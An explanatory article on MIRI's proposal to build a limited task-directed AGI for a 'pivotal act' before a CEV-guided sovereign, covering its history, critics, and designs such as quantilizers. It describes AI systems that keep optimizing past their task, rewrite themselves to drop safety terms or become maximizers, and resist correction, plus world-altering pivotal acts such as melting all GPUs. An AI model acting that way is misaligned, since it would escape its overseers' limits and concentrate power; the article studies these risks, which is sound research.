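# Task-directed AGI and pivotal acts as a first stage before a sovereign AI guided by extrapolated volition

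## The two-stage plan and where it came from

The two-stage plan is a proposal for getting humanity safely through the invention of machines far more intelligent than people. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, developed it from about 2015. In the first stage, a project builds a general-purpose AI that carries out limited orders from people and then stops. The project gives this AI one job large enough to keep anyone else from building a superintelligence that would kill everyone. In the second stage, with that danger removed, people work out how to build a different AI, which acts on its own authority over the long run and aims at what humanity would want if people knew and understood more.

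The plan responds to the alignment problem, which is the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason and learn across the whole range of things people do, and a superintelligence far outdoes people at nearly all of them. MIRI's researchers expect a superintelligence with the wrong goals to destroy humanity in the course of pursuing them. One project's caution cannot protect the world, because a less careful project can make the fatal mistake a year later. So the people who first learn to build AGI safely urgently need to stop everyone else from getting it wrong. They also face the much deeper problem of deciding what a superintelligence should do with the future. The plan is to use a limited AI for the urgent task and postpone the deeper one. MIRI calls the urgent task a "pivotal act", an action that decisively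 improves humanity's long-run prospects.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The vocabulary comes from chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible superintelligences by what they do for their owners. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world in pursuit of broad, long-range goals.

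MIRI's task AI is a genie with an extra restriction: its orders must be limited in scope. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky defined it on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles for which he wrote much of the AI material. *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that follows a series of orders from people, each of which can be completed with a bounded amount of effort and resources, after which extra effort gains nothing. His stock example, in Yudkowsky (2016), *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, is an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink. A safe task AI stops once the cars are painted, rather than filling the galaxy with pink cars or painting everything in sight in case some of it turns out to be a car. A sovereign has no such stopping point. Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology* describes it as an AI that would "neither require nor accept further direction", and as the kind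 of friendly AI that is hardest to build but tempts its makers least.

Bostrom doubted that genies and sovereigns differ very deeply in safety. A genie that took commands literally would be dangerous, so builders would want one that understands and serves the intention behind a command. Such a genie would need much of the same understanding of human wishes as a good sovereign. Builders could also have the genie describe a command's likely results and ask for confirmation before acting, but they could build the same preview into a sovereign.

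Yudkowsky was aware of this worry too. Early drafts of his task AI page, which survive in the edit history on the forum LessWrong, include among the arguments against genies that the reduced difficulty "might be merely illusory". He first defined a genie as an AI that relies mainly on people to see which short-term steps lead to good long-term results, and only later made the bounded task the core of the definition. These properties are separate, as one draft points out, because an AI could follow orders faithfully and still have no limit on its powers. Bostrom's doubt applies mostly to obedience as a source of safety. It has less force against boundedness, because "finish this job and change little else" seems to demand less knowledge of what people value than "do what I would really want", though the whole first stage depends on how much less.

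### CEV, from first target to second

The two-stage plan followed a single-stage plan to build a superintelligence that would act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, described this as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we wished to be, and had grown up further together. If Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his extrapolated wish is for box B. The AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes in this way and act where the results agree. Yudkowsky meant this for the first superintelligence because he expected no second chance. Falling computing prices were making it easier for a careless group to build a self-improving AI, so the good one had to come first. But he thought its programmers had no special moral privileges, and that any list of principles they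 wrote into it would make their own errors permanent. Under CEV, they needed only a good enough starting procedure, an "initial dynamic", which humanity's extrapolated wishes could then rewrite, replace or switch off to correct any errors.

In Yudkowsky's 2004 plan, a single AI would deal with the emergency and, he hoped, also give humanity "a breathing space to grow up". In the later plan, a task AI provides the breathing space, and people use some of it to learn how to build the kind of AI that the 2004 plan relied on.

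Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* makes the reversal explicit. It describes CEV as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence for someone extremely confident they can align it on a complicated target, but a bad choice for anybody's first attempt. It suggests that everyone inside a project might be able to accept CEV as the goal for their second AI, and adds in parentheses, "The first AI should probably be a Task AGI." It gives as reasons that CEV is an open-ended mission, that the goal refers back to itself in odd ways, and that even a phrase like "know more" is hard to pin down. It says CEV would make sense as a first target only if it proved formally simpler than it looks and AGI were far enough off to allow a great deal of preparation. If AGI is twenty years away or less, the page recommends a task AI and a relatively simple pivotal act.

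CEV has a role in the first stage, even though nobody builds it then, as something everyone can agree in advance to try once the immediate danger is over. The page compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree that experiment should settle it. People with quite different values might likewise accept CEV as a procedure before knowing its results, and set up commitments now to hold the eventual builders to it. Such an agreement matters a good deal to people outside the project, because whoever controls the task AI will have enormous power for a while, and agreeing on CEV amounts to a promise about how that power will end.

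### The backward chain of 2017

MIRI gave its fullest public statement of the strategy in an appeal for donations (MIRI, 2017). MIRI started from a desired outcome, asked for the most likely way it could come about, and repeated the question until the answer was something people can do today. The result was a chain of eight numbered steps.

The chain begins with good long-run outcomes for all sentient beings (step 1). MIRI thought that people could say very little with confidence about what these would look like, and that anyone who rushed to lock in one conception of the best future would probably get both the conception and its execution catastrophically wrong. Humanity therefore needs a stable period (step 2) in which to gain the knowledge and abilities for reaching sound conclusions. These might include better judgment among decision-makers and a full solution to alignment for autonomous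 AGI. CEV does not appear in the chain. The public strategy left the target of the second stage open, and the idea that it should be a CEV-guided sovereign comes from Arbital.

A stable period in turn requires ending the acute risk period (step 3), when some project could destroy humanity by building a misaligned superintelligence. This step divides the plan into two stages because MIRI expected irreversible decisions about the long-term future to turn out catastrophically if people made them under strong time pressure. That pressure therefore has to end before people make those decisions.

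MIRI expected that ending the risk period would require a risk-mitigating technology (step 4). The post mentions "a number of plausible future technologies" without naming any. MIRI thought the most likely way to get one soon enough was development work by task-directed AGI (step 5), because it predicted that AGI would arrive before any other technology capable of ending the risk period. It also predicted that a project that could use early AGI safely at all could use it to automate a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering tasks. The developer might be anything from a small startup to a large multinational collaboration.

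For this the project has to build a "minimal aligned AGI" (step 6), an aligned AGI with the fewest capabilities that will do the job, since every added capability makes alignment harder. Some readers took the phrase to mean a *minimally aligned* AGI and thought MIRI was excusing shoddy safety work. Rob Bensinger of MIRI corrected them in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*. He wrote that developers should over-engineer the system for safety while keeping its capabilities to the minimum, and that a good design should still work, or fail safely, if the system turns out much smarter than they intended.

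MIRI named two conditions that any successful project would have to meet. First, the project must be "operationally adequate" and hold a technological lead long enough to spend substantial time on safety (step 7a). Adequacy covers strong security, secrecy about research results, trustworthy command, commitment to the common good, a habit of looking for hidden flaws, sufficient resources and a heavy emphasis on alignment. Bensinger's post and the replies beneath it explain that trustworthy command means, among other things, that non-technical leaders cannot interfere if the technical leaders need to delete the code or abandon the project. MIRI wrote that no project then in existence met all the conditions in 7a. Second, the developers must understand which problems the parts of their system are working on, and why those parts are safe and effective in combination (step 7b). This requires people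 to steer the field early toward designs that permit such understanding (step 8), because MIRI expected that most approaches to AGI would be hard to align after the fact without delays of several years. MIRI placed its own research at step 8.

Some steps in this argument could fail without undermining the others. Steps 1 to 3 are an argument against haste, and someone could accept them while expecting nothing from AGI. The move from step 3 to step 5 depends on guesses about technology. If governments could end the acute risk period by agreement, with no new invention, steps 1 to 3 would still hold, but the case for building a task AI would lose its basis. MIRI partly acknowledged this in a footnote saying that other, less probable paths to a good outcome deserve some of the world's resources.

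Bensinger described the chain as what MIRI would be least surprised to see *given* that things turn out well, so it doesn't imply that the plan will probably succeed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that good outcomes had a one-in-ten chance and that this route accounted for seven-tenths of them. It would then be by far the most likely way to succeed, but the chance of succeeding through it would be only 7%.

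### When the plan changed

MIRI once intended to build a friendly superintelligence itself. In a video posted online in 2011, Yudkowsky said that his job at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, was first to work out how to build a friendly AI and then to build one. He reasoned that somebody had to do it, and "'Someone' is us." A commenter quoted these remarks in a long argument under Wei Dai (2025), *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. Wei Dai, who had been arguing against the project since 2004, writes that in about 2013 MIRI still planned to build a world-altering friendly AI, of the type that people later called a sovereign.

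Task-directed AGI first appears in writing in 2015. A chronology that one participant in the argument generated with an AI search tool says the Arbital page on the subject was created on June 9 of that year. That date is consistent with Yudkowsky's typology page, which sets task-directed AGI beside the autonomous kind and was last edited on December 30, 2015. In March 2016 Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had "recently become more interested" in sponsoring technical work on the problems of task AI. One commenter under Wei Dai's essay remembers an intentional switch "around 2016", without much confidence in the year, from designing a CEV-guided sovereign to designing a limited science-and-engineering AI that would stabilize the world. A team of researchers, probably running as software copies of human minds, would then solve the full problem. MIRI presented this strategy to the public as its mainline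 route in the December 2017 fundraiser post, about two and a half years after the Arbital page was created, so the change was probably gradual.

The reasons for the change are less well documented than its timing. Issa Rice, who has compiled timelines of MIRI's history, complained in the comments on Bensinger's clarifications that MIRI had never explained its move from one step to two. He also wondered whether there were now three, with a minimal aligned AGI building a task AI that would help build a sovereign. The fundraiser post's numbering suggests a single machine, since step 5 covers its use and step 6 its construction. Wei Dai attributes MIRI's retreat from the old plan mainly to new evidence that alignment was technically hard. The Arbital page on CEV gives similar reasons for the ordering, that CEV is too difficult for a first try and that there is too little time, but it doesn't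 say what changed Yudkowsky's mind after 2004.

### Who was supposed to do it

Wei Dai originally wrote in his essay that MIRI planned "to build a Friendly AI to take over the world". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade, and in his experience the plan had always been to make technical progress on alignment, grow a public field that could help, and improve the judgment of the people who would make the big decisions. Wei Dai changed the wording to "world-altering" and specified that he was describing the plan as of about 2013.

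Jessica Taylor, who once worked at MIRI, disagreed in the comment *What about the "Task AGI" and "pivotal act" stuff?*. She argued that MIRI's writing on task AI at the very least advised others to think seriously about taking over the world with an aligned AI. She recalled conversations at MIRI about possible pivotal acts, such as melting all the GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on. When she suggested using AI to earn billions of dollars, she was told that it had to be "much bigger than that to fix the game board". She also pointed to the Arbital page's warning that a task AI would keep tempting its users for as long as they had it, which she read as an admission that the plan concentrates power massively. MIRI also expected the leading project to be so far ahead that a deliberately limited AI, much less efficient than it could be, would still be enough, and a lead that large also means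 concentrated power.

Habryka did not dispute most of this. He objected that there is a "huge enormous gulf" between trying to take over the world and advising someone who will build extremely powerful AI anyway, ideally someone with as much legitimacy as possible, to use it to prevent hostile superintelligences. He thinks more people should give that advice, and gives it himself. When pressed, the two disagreed less than it had seemed. Taylor said she had never claimed it was clear that MIRI meant to act alone. Habryka said he could not rule out that MIRI had also planned to build such a system, though he thought it unlikely.

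Wei Dai partly agreed with Taylor, believing that a modified plan, with a task AI in place of the sovereign, lasted well beyond 2013. He guessed that people at MIRI had different intentions, and that Yudkowsky was the most influential and the most eager to be personally involved in building a world-altering AI. Another participant, who moved to the Bay Area in 2015, remembered an aim somewhere in between, which was to work out the concepts that would let a field close to AGI build a minimal AGI able to shut down AI research.

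The published texts favor Habryka's account of 2017 and Wei Dai's account of 2011. The 2011 video is unambiguous. Bensinger wrote that the 2017 chain was never MIRI's organizational plan and that MIRI was "not trying to develop AGI". The public record for the years just after 2017 is too thin to settle much, because MIRI kept most of its research confidential for four or five years. Habryka acknowledges that some of that work may have been an attempt to build an aligned system.

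Which objections apply depends on who carries out the plan. Wei Dai argued that under the old plan MIRI relied on its own contested theory of ethics, that a small team could never be sure it had found every hidden safety problem, and that success would give a small group world-altering power. Dai also argued that most of the world would not have trusted that group if it had known about the plan, and that MIRI's example drew others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, into the race. The objection about trust is strong against a private team acting in secret but much weaker against an adviser who hopes that a legitimate project will act. The objection about power applies no matter who carries out the plan.

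Steven Byrnes, another participant, replied that listing the plan's faults was not enough to reject it, because its defenders had always granted that it was very bad but thought every alternative was worse. Wei Dai's alternative was to delay AI and use embryo selection or cloning to raise a generation of far more capable researchers before anyone tried to build a friendly AI. Byrnes doubted that more geniuses would help, since most of those alive today have not worked on AI safety. MIRI has since moved toward delay and now works for an international ban, which Habryka counts as a pivotal act too.

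## Why a bounded task was thought easier to align

A two-stage plan makes sense only if the first AI is much easier to align than the second. Otherwise, a project could build the sovereign directly and skip the dangerous period in between. Yudkowsky guessed on Arbital that aiming for a task AI might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult" while leaving the AI strong enough for a pivotal act. He gave four reasons: a task AI can consult its operators, its builders can limit its power, its work ends, and one task is easier to specify than everything people value.

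### Four advantages and their conditions

A task AI can consult its operators before and during its work, whereas a sovereign must settle hard cases by itself. Consultation helps only if the AI notices that a case is ambiguous, since an AI that is confidently wrong about an order has no reason to ask. The operators must also be able to judge what the AI shows them. In a 2022 list of lethal difficulties, Yudkowsky argued that people could not check a plan for a pivotal act well enough to make an untrusted AI safe, because the plan would depend on things the AI had worked out and they had not. If he is right, operators can clarify their orders but can't be relied on to catch a bad plan.

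A task AI's power can be capped because it needs only enough ability for its task. A sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could, since more ability always serves an open-ended goal. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Minimality principle*, applied the reasoning behind MIRI's minimal aligned AGI to the choice of plan. He argued that the first advanced AI should carry out the least dangerous plan that keeps the next AIs from destroying the world six months later. He measured a plan's danger by the thinking it requires of the AI, so a plan that needs less dangerous thinking is preferable even if it involves more physical actions that look risky. For example, searching for strategies across every field is more dangerous than searching within one. He suggested a design that does most of its routine work within single fields. Its wider searches would be rare and visible, and would need permission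 beforehand and a check of the results.

Builders could also leave out whole abilities. Yudkowsky's examples include an oracle; an AI that barely modifies itself, so that its makers know most of its workings; and a "behaviorist genie", which understands the material world very well but models human minds only in very limited ways. A sovereign could hardly work out what humanity would want without a detailed model of human minds.

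But the cap cannot be very low. In the 2022 list, Yudkowsky claimed that an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to perform any pivotal act. He compared an AI performing such an act to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its builders actively maintain the properties that keep it stable. He also doubted that anyone could give a system one skill without also giving it closely related ones, because whatever enables it to drive red cars will enable it to drive blue ones. So a cap may spare the builders from aligning an AI of unlimited intelligence, but they still have to align one capable of killing everyone.

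The third advantage is that a task ends, which limits how far a mistake can spread. A task AI that slightly misunderstands a job may just do that job slightly wrong, while a sovereign with a slightly wrong goal would keep pursuing it with growing power until the error had shaped everything. However, designing an AI that stops when its task is done is itself a research problem.

Finally, a task is easier to describe. Telling an AI to cure cancer without killing the patients or causing other damage is hard, but it might be simpler than giving the AI a complete account of what is good. Yudkowsky assumed that the operators can find a task that is both valuable and big enough, so some of the difficulty shifts from specifying the AI's goals to the operators' judgment in choosing its task.

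Despite all this, he advised researchers to think about sovereigns first, because people who start with task AIs may dismiss problems too early. He wanted them to list everything that could go wrong with a sovereign, then check which of those problems each task AI design actually made easier.

### The layers underneath CEV

The case against CEV as a first target is clearest in Arbital's sketch of how someone might build it. CEV's terms are so hard to define that programmers probably cannot code the procedure directly. They might first need an AI that does what they know they mean, carrying out each instruction in the sense the speaker would recognize as intended. That ability is itself too complicated to specify formally, so the AI has to learn it. CEV would then run on top of this AI, which would run on top of a system for learning goals. Even this three-layer arrangement may last only until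 the AI first rewrites itself.

An error low in this structure affects everything above it. If the goal learner slightly misunderstands what its teachers mean, the AI will misread the instruction to carry out CEV and then pursue its misreading without limit. A task AI doesn't need the top layer. It may also need only a simpler middle layer, because it has to understand just one instruction, and its operators can choose one that is easy to understand.

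Both kinds of AI need the bottom layer, though. The builders of a task AI and of a sovereign both have to work out how to get a powerful AI to adopt any chosen goal at all, and to keep it as it becomes more capable. The layered structure is a good argument that CEV is harder, but the shared bottom layer is the main reason to think the two projects might have most of their difficulty in common.

Yudkowsky kept this ranking after he had lost most of his hope. In the 2022 list, he said CEV could not be taught to an AI on the first try because what it would have to learn is "too weird and complicated". He considered an AI that accepts correction, without wanting exactly what people want, less unworkable than CEV "but still lethally unworkable", because accepting correction conflicts with how goal-seeking systems tend to work. He did not think either was impossible in principle, but he thought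 nobody was on course to achieve either in time.

### The strawberry test

Yudkowsky's standard example of a hard task with almost no moral content is to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to the cellular but not the molecular level, and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry cell by cell is far beyond ordinary biotechnology, so an AI that does it must be very capable. If it makes strawberries rather than something else, its builders have shown that they can direct it. If it then stops, they have also shown that it either accepts limits or has a very good sense of what people mean by doing nothing.

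MIRI's side of the debate came to use "strawberry alignment" for the ability to use an AGI safely for a job like this, and "CEV alignment" for the ability to have it safely carry out a procedure like CEV. Supporters of the two-stage plan think strawberry alignment is vastly easier, and that it is close in difficulty and kind to what a pivotal act would require. They grant that strawberry alignment would be more brittle, because safety would depend heavily on people picking exactly the right tasks and procedures.

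Critics have argued that the strawberry test is misleading because a well-aligned AI could fail it. Almost two people die every second, and an AI that cared about them would be unlikely to make the strawberries and then do nothing. To pass, an AI must be extremely capable but indifferent to anything else it could do, and that combination may be harder to produce than the alignment people actually need.

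Comparing a pivotal act to copying a strawberry also makes the plan look easier than it is. A strawberry is a physical object, and people can check the copy under a microscope. An order to prevent unsafe AI projects for some years, with as little disruption to the world as possible, depends on what counts as unsafe and what counts as disruption. If the order also has to protect honest public debate about the future, the AI needs a fairly deep understanding of human values. Reliably giving it that understanding would be a good part of the work needed for a sovereign. So the plan has the advantage of a simple description only if someone can find a pivotal act that, like copying a strawberry, can be specified with little reference to human values.

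### Staying far from outcomes worse than extinction

Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* makes a different kind of argument, based on how bad the failures could be. A hyperexistential risk is the risk of an AI producing an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. The page argues that an AGI's design should be far from any design that would produce such an outcome, so that no simple accident can turn one into the other.

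If builders wrote a function V that scores every possible future exactly as human values would, and put it into their first AGI, the AI would bring about the best future it could reach. But an AI that maximizes −V would bring about the worst, and the two programs may differ by a single minus sign. In a badly designed system, a cosmic ray that flips one bit could be enough to turn one into the other. V also exposes the AI to extortion, because a rival who wants something from it can threaten to bring about the future with the lowest score. Unless the builders have made the AI immune to extortion, giving it V gives others a reason to make that future possible.

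An obvious patch is to add a decoy term, W, to the AI's utility function (the score it tries to maximize), so that U = V + W. W makes the worst possible outcome one in which someone writes a particular meaningless string of characters on a piece of paper. If the sign of U then flips, the AI fills the universe with pieces of paper bearing the string, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. An extortionist would threaten to print the string rather than to harm people.

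The patch fails because a capable AI can redesign itself. The AI wants to prevent the string, and it would notice that nothing was likely to produce the string except its own utility function's mention of it. The simplest way to prevent the string is therefore to leave W out of its successor's utility function. The successor then has only V, and flipping one sign would again turn its utility function into −V.

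A second patch makes W refer to an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway. Deleting W would no longer prevent the event, so the AI would have a reason to keep the term. The builders would then have to weight W so that the AI puts a little effort into preventing the event and doesn't neglect V. This balance looks awkward because the decoy protects people only if an AI with a flipped sign would rather cause the harmless event than attack the things V assigns value to. That requires a heavy weight, which also gives the normal AI a reason to put more and more effort into making the event slightly less likely.

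With a task AI, the builders can avoid the problem by never writing V into it. An AI that avoids large effects, except those its operators have approved, also avoids terrible ones without needing a description of which are worst. If the sign of its utility function were flipped, the result would then be nothing worse than paperclips. This gives no comparable protection against ordinary extinction, because any AI strong enough for a pivotal act is close to one that would destroy the world if its internal limits failed. The builders can only guard against extinction by preventing errors, much as calculator makers ensure that 17 + 17 does not come out as −34. Outcomes worse than extinction are a much smaller target, so builders have a realistic chance of staying well away from them.

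An early task AI should not try to learn human values in general (V), because information sufficient to find V is also sufficient to find the worst possible outcome under V. The AI could still learn from examples that people have labeled, if they gave death and everything worse than death the same label. Even then, it might learn the true V by accident.

Two readers raised objections in the comments on the article. One pointed out that an AI with this indifference would choose wrongly if forced to pick between extinction and something worse, and that it would not help a gravely ill person who begged to die. That objection matters less for a task AI, which can leave such decisions to its operators, than for a sovereign. The other reader doubted that anyone can learn what people value without learning what they dread, since finding out whether someone values being free of pain requires comparing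 that state with being in pain.

The second objection has become more pressing. Developers train today's language models on enormous quantities of human writing, which contains a great deal of information about what people fear. Keeping information about V's worst outcomes out of such a system is probably impossible. Developers could still keep those outcomes out of its goals, but this separation is weaker because the system already contains the information.

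Still, this argument would favor a task AI even if a sovereign were just as likely to work. The builders of a sovereign guided by CEV must give it V, or directions for finding V, as its goal.

### Christiano's pseudo-genie

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the sharpest criticism of the four advantages, in a long exchange with Yudkowsky in the comments on Arbital's task AI page. Christiano was working on what he called act-based agents, which follow people's short-term preferences about what the AI should do, often by predicting what a person would say. Unlike a genie, which asks for its orders, an act-based agent mostly guesses them. Christiano thought that insisting on real orders added little safety and had major drawbacks.

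Christiano argued by constructing a pseudo-genie from any genie design that behaves safely with people involved. The pseudo-genie works the same way as the original, except that whenever the original would consult a person or give one a chance to intervene, the pseudo-genie does so only with a small probability. Otherwise, it predicts the person's response and acts as if it had received it. Christiano's weak claim was that the pseudo-genie fails catastrophically only if it predicts wrongly or if the original genie would have failed too. His strong claim was that, as long as the person behaves sensibly, only a prediction that looks obviously and badly wrong could cause the catastrophe. He set aside one exception, in which the AI believes it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the person, and predicts accordingly.

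The drawback of a real genie is that people have to take part in every medium-term and long-term decision. Christiano expected this to become impractical quickly, because some of those decisions would require advice from other AIs, which would need human decisions of their own. To use made-up numbers, if each decision required advice from ten AIs and each AI needed one human decision, three rounds would require more than a thousand human decisions.

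Christiano expected the predictions to contain errors, but mostly harmless ones. Alignment researchers worry about an AI that skillfully pursues alien goals, and he saw no reason why misjudging a person's wishes should produce one. For instance, even without a subtle theory of human values, the pseudo-genie would predict that he wouldn't give an order that foreseeably led to his own death. He also doubted that an AI could follow instructions well without being able to predict what its user would count as harm. This last doubt, if correct, weakens the case that a task is easier to describe than human values in general.

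Yudkowsky replied that one of the two kinds of knowledge is much harder to acquire than the other. His example was a cautious, low-impact genie that makes a burrito. It doesn't have to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society, or whether making a burrito was the right thing to do. It can try not to affect things needlessly, report any large effects it expects, and let a person check. It will sometimes avoid harmless things and ask about unimportant ones, but that waste is acceptable. He thought this was far from trivial, and harder than most newcomers would expect, but still much easier than predicting harm so well that nobody needs to check.

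Yudkowsky largely accepted the weak claim, but thought the conversion would fail in practice because the genies worth building would not predict people reliably at the most critical moments. In one of his illustrations, a person can see inside ten barrels and an AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, but that barrel holds white balls. The person finds the mistake absurd, although the AI's inference was reasonable given its evidence. The barrels stand for questions of value that earlier answers don't settle, and Yudkowsky thought these were exactly the cases where a real person should be present.

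In another illustration, a person would say something vital in about one round of orders out of a hundred. If the rounds are independent, a real person has about a 63% chance of saying it at least once in a hundred rounds (1 − 0.99^100). An AI that always goes with its best guess would never predict the remark, because in any single round the person probably won't make it. The AI could fix this case by drawing its predictions at random according to their probabilities. But it would need the right probabilities for rare but vital remarks, and an AI that only partly understands people is likely to get those wrong.

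Yudkowsky also saw a reason to keep people involved even if an AI outperformed them on every well-defined problem. Intelligence alone does not determine what to value, or how stubbornly to resist blackmail. People already settle such questions acceptably, but an AI left to give itself orders might not.

Christiano and Yudkowsky were partly comparing different things. Christiano compared a genie with a system that guesses the orders a genie would be given, while Yudkowsky mainly wanted to compare a genie with a sovereign that runs something like CEV and decides by itself what is good in the long run. Yudkowsky gave a probability above 50% that building such a sovereign, and knowing that one has built it, is "a LOT harder". He also gave some probability to the possibility that nearly all the difficulty lies in problems common to both, such as getting an AI to do anything its makers specify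 and to keep doing so when it reflects on itself. In that case, he wrote, moving from the genie to the sovereign might add only 1% more real difficulty.

Christiano's construction keeps the task limited, because a pseudo-genie copied from a bounded genie still does bounded jobs. It mainly weakens the argument that consulting operators makes an AI safer. If the construction works, it makes the first stage easier to run. It also makes the two stages harder to tell apart, because an AI that carries out a long series of guessed orders, with only occasional human checks, begins to resemble a sovereign.

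Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about more than genies. Yudkowsky compared building a safe superhuman AI to building a space shuttle that explodes if one rubber seal is at the wrong temperature, and suspected that Christiano did not share his sense that small flaws add up to disaster. Christiano attributed most of their practical differences to different approaches to research. Elsewhere on Arbital, he argued that researchers could feasibly reduce almost all of these problems to ordinary machine learning problems. Yudkowsky said he was nervous about whether anyone could test that disagreement before failure would be fatal.

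### When two stages beat one

The two-stage plan has more places to fail. It succeeds only if every link in it holds, so it beats a direct attempt at a sovereign only if

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ > s

where each p is the chance that a link holds, given that the earlier ones did, and s is the chance that a direct attempt succeeds. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that a project has a 0.5 chance of aligning its task AI. The pivotal act then has a 0.8 chance of working, the interim a 0.7 chance of passing without abuse or collapse, and the researchers a 0.8 chance of learning to align a sovereign. There is a 0.9 chance that those in control then launch it as promised. The product is about 0.20. If a direct attempt has a 0.05 chance, the two-stage plan is four times as likely to succeed.

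The probabilities of the last four links multiply to about 0.40, so even if the first stage goes perfectly, the plan fails about 60% of the time. With these numbers, a task AI has to be at least two and a half times as likely to work as a direct sovereign for the plan to have an equal chance of success.

A direct attempt to build a sovereign must first solve the problems that both kinds of AI pose, with probability h, and then the extra problems of a sovereign, with probability g, so it succeeds with probability h × g. If a task AI needs only the shared problems solved, the two-stage plan succeeds with probability h × q, where q is the chance that all the later steps then succeed. When the two plans are compared, h cancels, so the two-stage plan is more likely to succeed only if q is greater than g. The difficulty of the shared problems therefore doesn't affect which plan is better, though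 it does affect whether anybody survives.

| Invented case | h | g | q | Two stages | Direct sovereign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign much harder | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Nearly all difficulty shared | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Nearly all shared, short and easy interim | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Shared part very hard, sovereign harder still | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.008 | 0.0002 |

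The second row uses a 99% chance of getting past the extra problems, a rough translation of Yudkowsky's "1% more real difficulty". This is a little unfair to the two-stage plan. If a sovereign were hardly any harder to build than a task AI, people would learn to build one soon after the pivotal act, and the interim would be short. The third row therefore raises the chance of a safe interim to 0.95 and the chance of aligning the sovereign to 0.99. The direct route still has better odds, because the two-stage plan also requires a successful pivotal act and handover of power.

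Yudkowsky's view that the sovereign is "more likely than not" much harder to align does not settle whether two stages are better. For a project that knows either the first or the third row is true, but not which, two stages are better only if the first row has a probability above about 51%. That threshold rises to about 66% if the interim stays as risky as in the second row. "More likely than not" would therefore roughly justify the plan or fall slightly short, depending on how dangerous the interim is.

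Some more recent evidence on g, though not very firm, comes from the comments on *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?*, a post from January 2026. One commenter restated the old argument for current AI, writing that working out what someone means by an instruction isn't trivial but is simpler than working out what that person wants over all possible futures, let alone what all of humanity wants. The author agreed that nobody should aim for CEV now, but had written the first three of the post's four main problems mostly with helpful, instruction-following AI in mind. Only the last was specifically about aligning an AI with human values. The author added that an AI whose intelligence can grow without limit might need something like CEV, since instruction-following might not hold up at very high levels of intelligence.

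*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* supports the same conclusion. Its author considers most current language models fairly well aligned, and would find it a close call whether to trust the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, or that of a median human, but remains very worried about future systems. If a language model can learn this much of what people value, the content of human values may be less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2015, and a larger share of the remaining difficulty also applies to a task AI. That would raise g and weaken the case for two stages. Reversing the case would still take strong confidence that a first attempt at a sovereign would work, which hardly anyone in this debate has expressed.

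Comparing chances of success also treats all failures as equally bad. If a direct sovereign's failures include outcomes worse than extinction, even a tiny chance of them can matter. If such an outcome were a thousand times as bad as a good future would be good, with extinction counted as zero, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of it would cancel ten percentage points of extra success. In the third row of the table, where the direct route leads by about sixteen points, a chance of one in six thousand would cancel the lead.

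## Limiting how hard and how widely the task AI acts

An AI may keep working on a goal even after achieving it. Suppose the operators order a task AI to paint one car pink, and its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility, but the AI can never be completely sure that the first is pink, because its camera might be faulty or the paint might peel. According to Arbital's *Mild optimization*, a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success still ranks above one with a 0.999 chance. The AI therefore has a reason to add another coat, guard the car and paint a few thousand spares. If using a little more energy always raises the chance of success slightly, the best plan uses all the energy the AI can get.

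One possible repair is satisficing, which lets the AI accept any plan with at least, say, a 95% chance of success. This allows a modest plan but doesn't require one, since a plan with a 99.999999% chance also qualifies. An AI that can rewrite itself might even meet the threshold by turning itself into a maximizer, which always takes the highest-scoring plan.

Researchers have proposed two main kinds of limit that might be more reliable. Mild optimization restricts how hard the AI searches for a better plan, and low impact restricts how much it changes beyond what it was told to change. Arbital recommends using both, because an AI with only an impact limit would try as hard as it could to push its impact toward zero, and would probably find any flaw in the definition of impact.

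### Quantilizers

The best-known design for mild optimization is the quantilizer. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarized. A quantilizer starts from a distribution over plans that people have some reason to trust, such as the plans a person might carry out, weighted by how likely they are to choose each one. It ranks these plans by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero it approaches a maximizer limited to plans the person might conceivably have chosen.

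The safety guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. Let γ(a) be the probability of plan a under the trusted distribution. The plans in the top fraction have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make the total 1 again. Its probability of choosing any plan, Q(a), is therefore at most γ(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the harm plan a would do, with c(a) never below zero. The quantilizer's expected harm is

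Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

So expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the AI picked a plan directly from the trusted distribution. The designers don't need to know what c is, so the bound covers harms they never thought of. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same bound on every possible harm achieves higher expected utility. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one, which is probably safe even without inspecting them.

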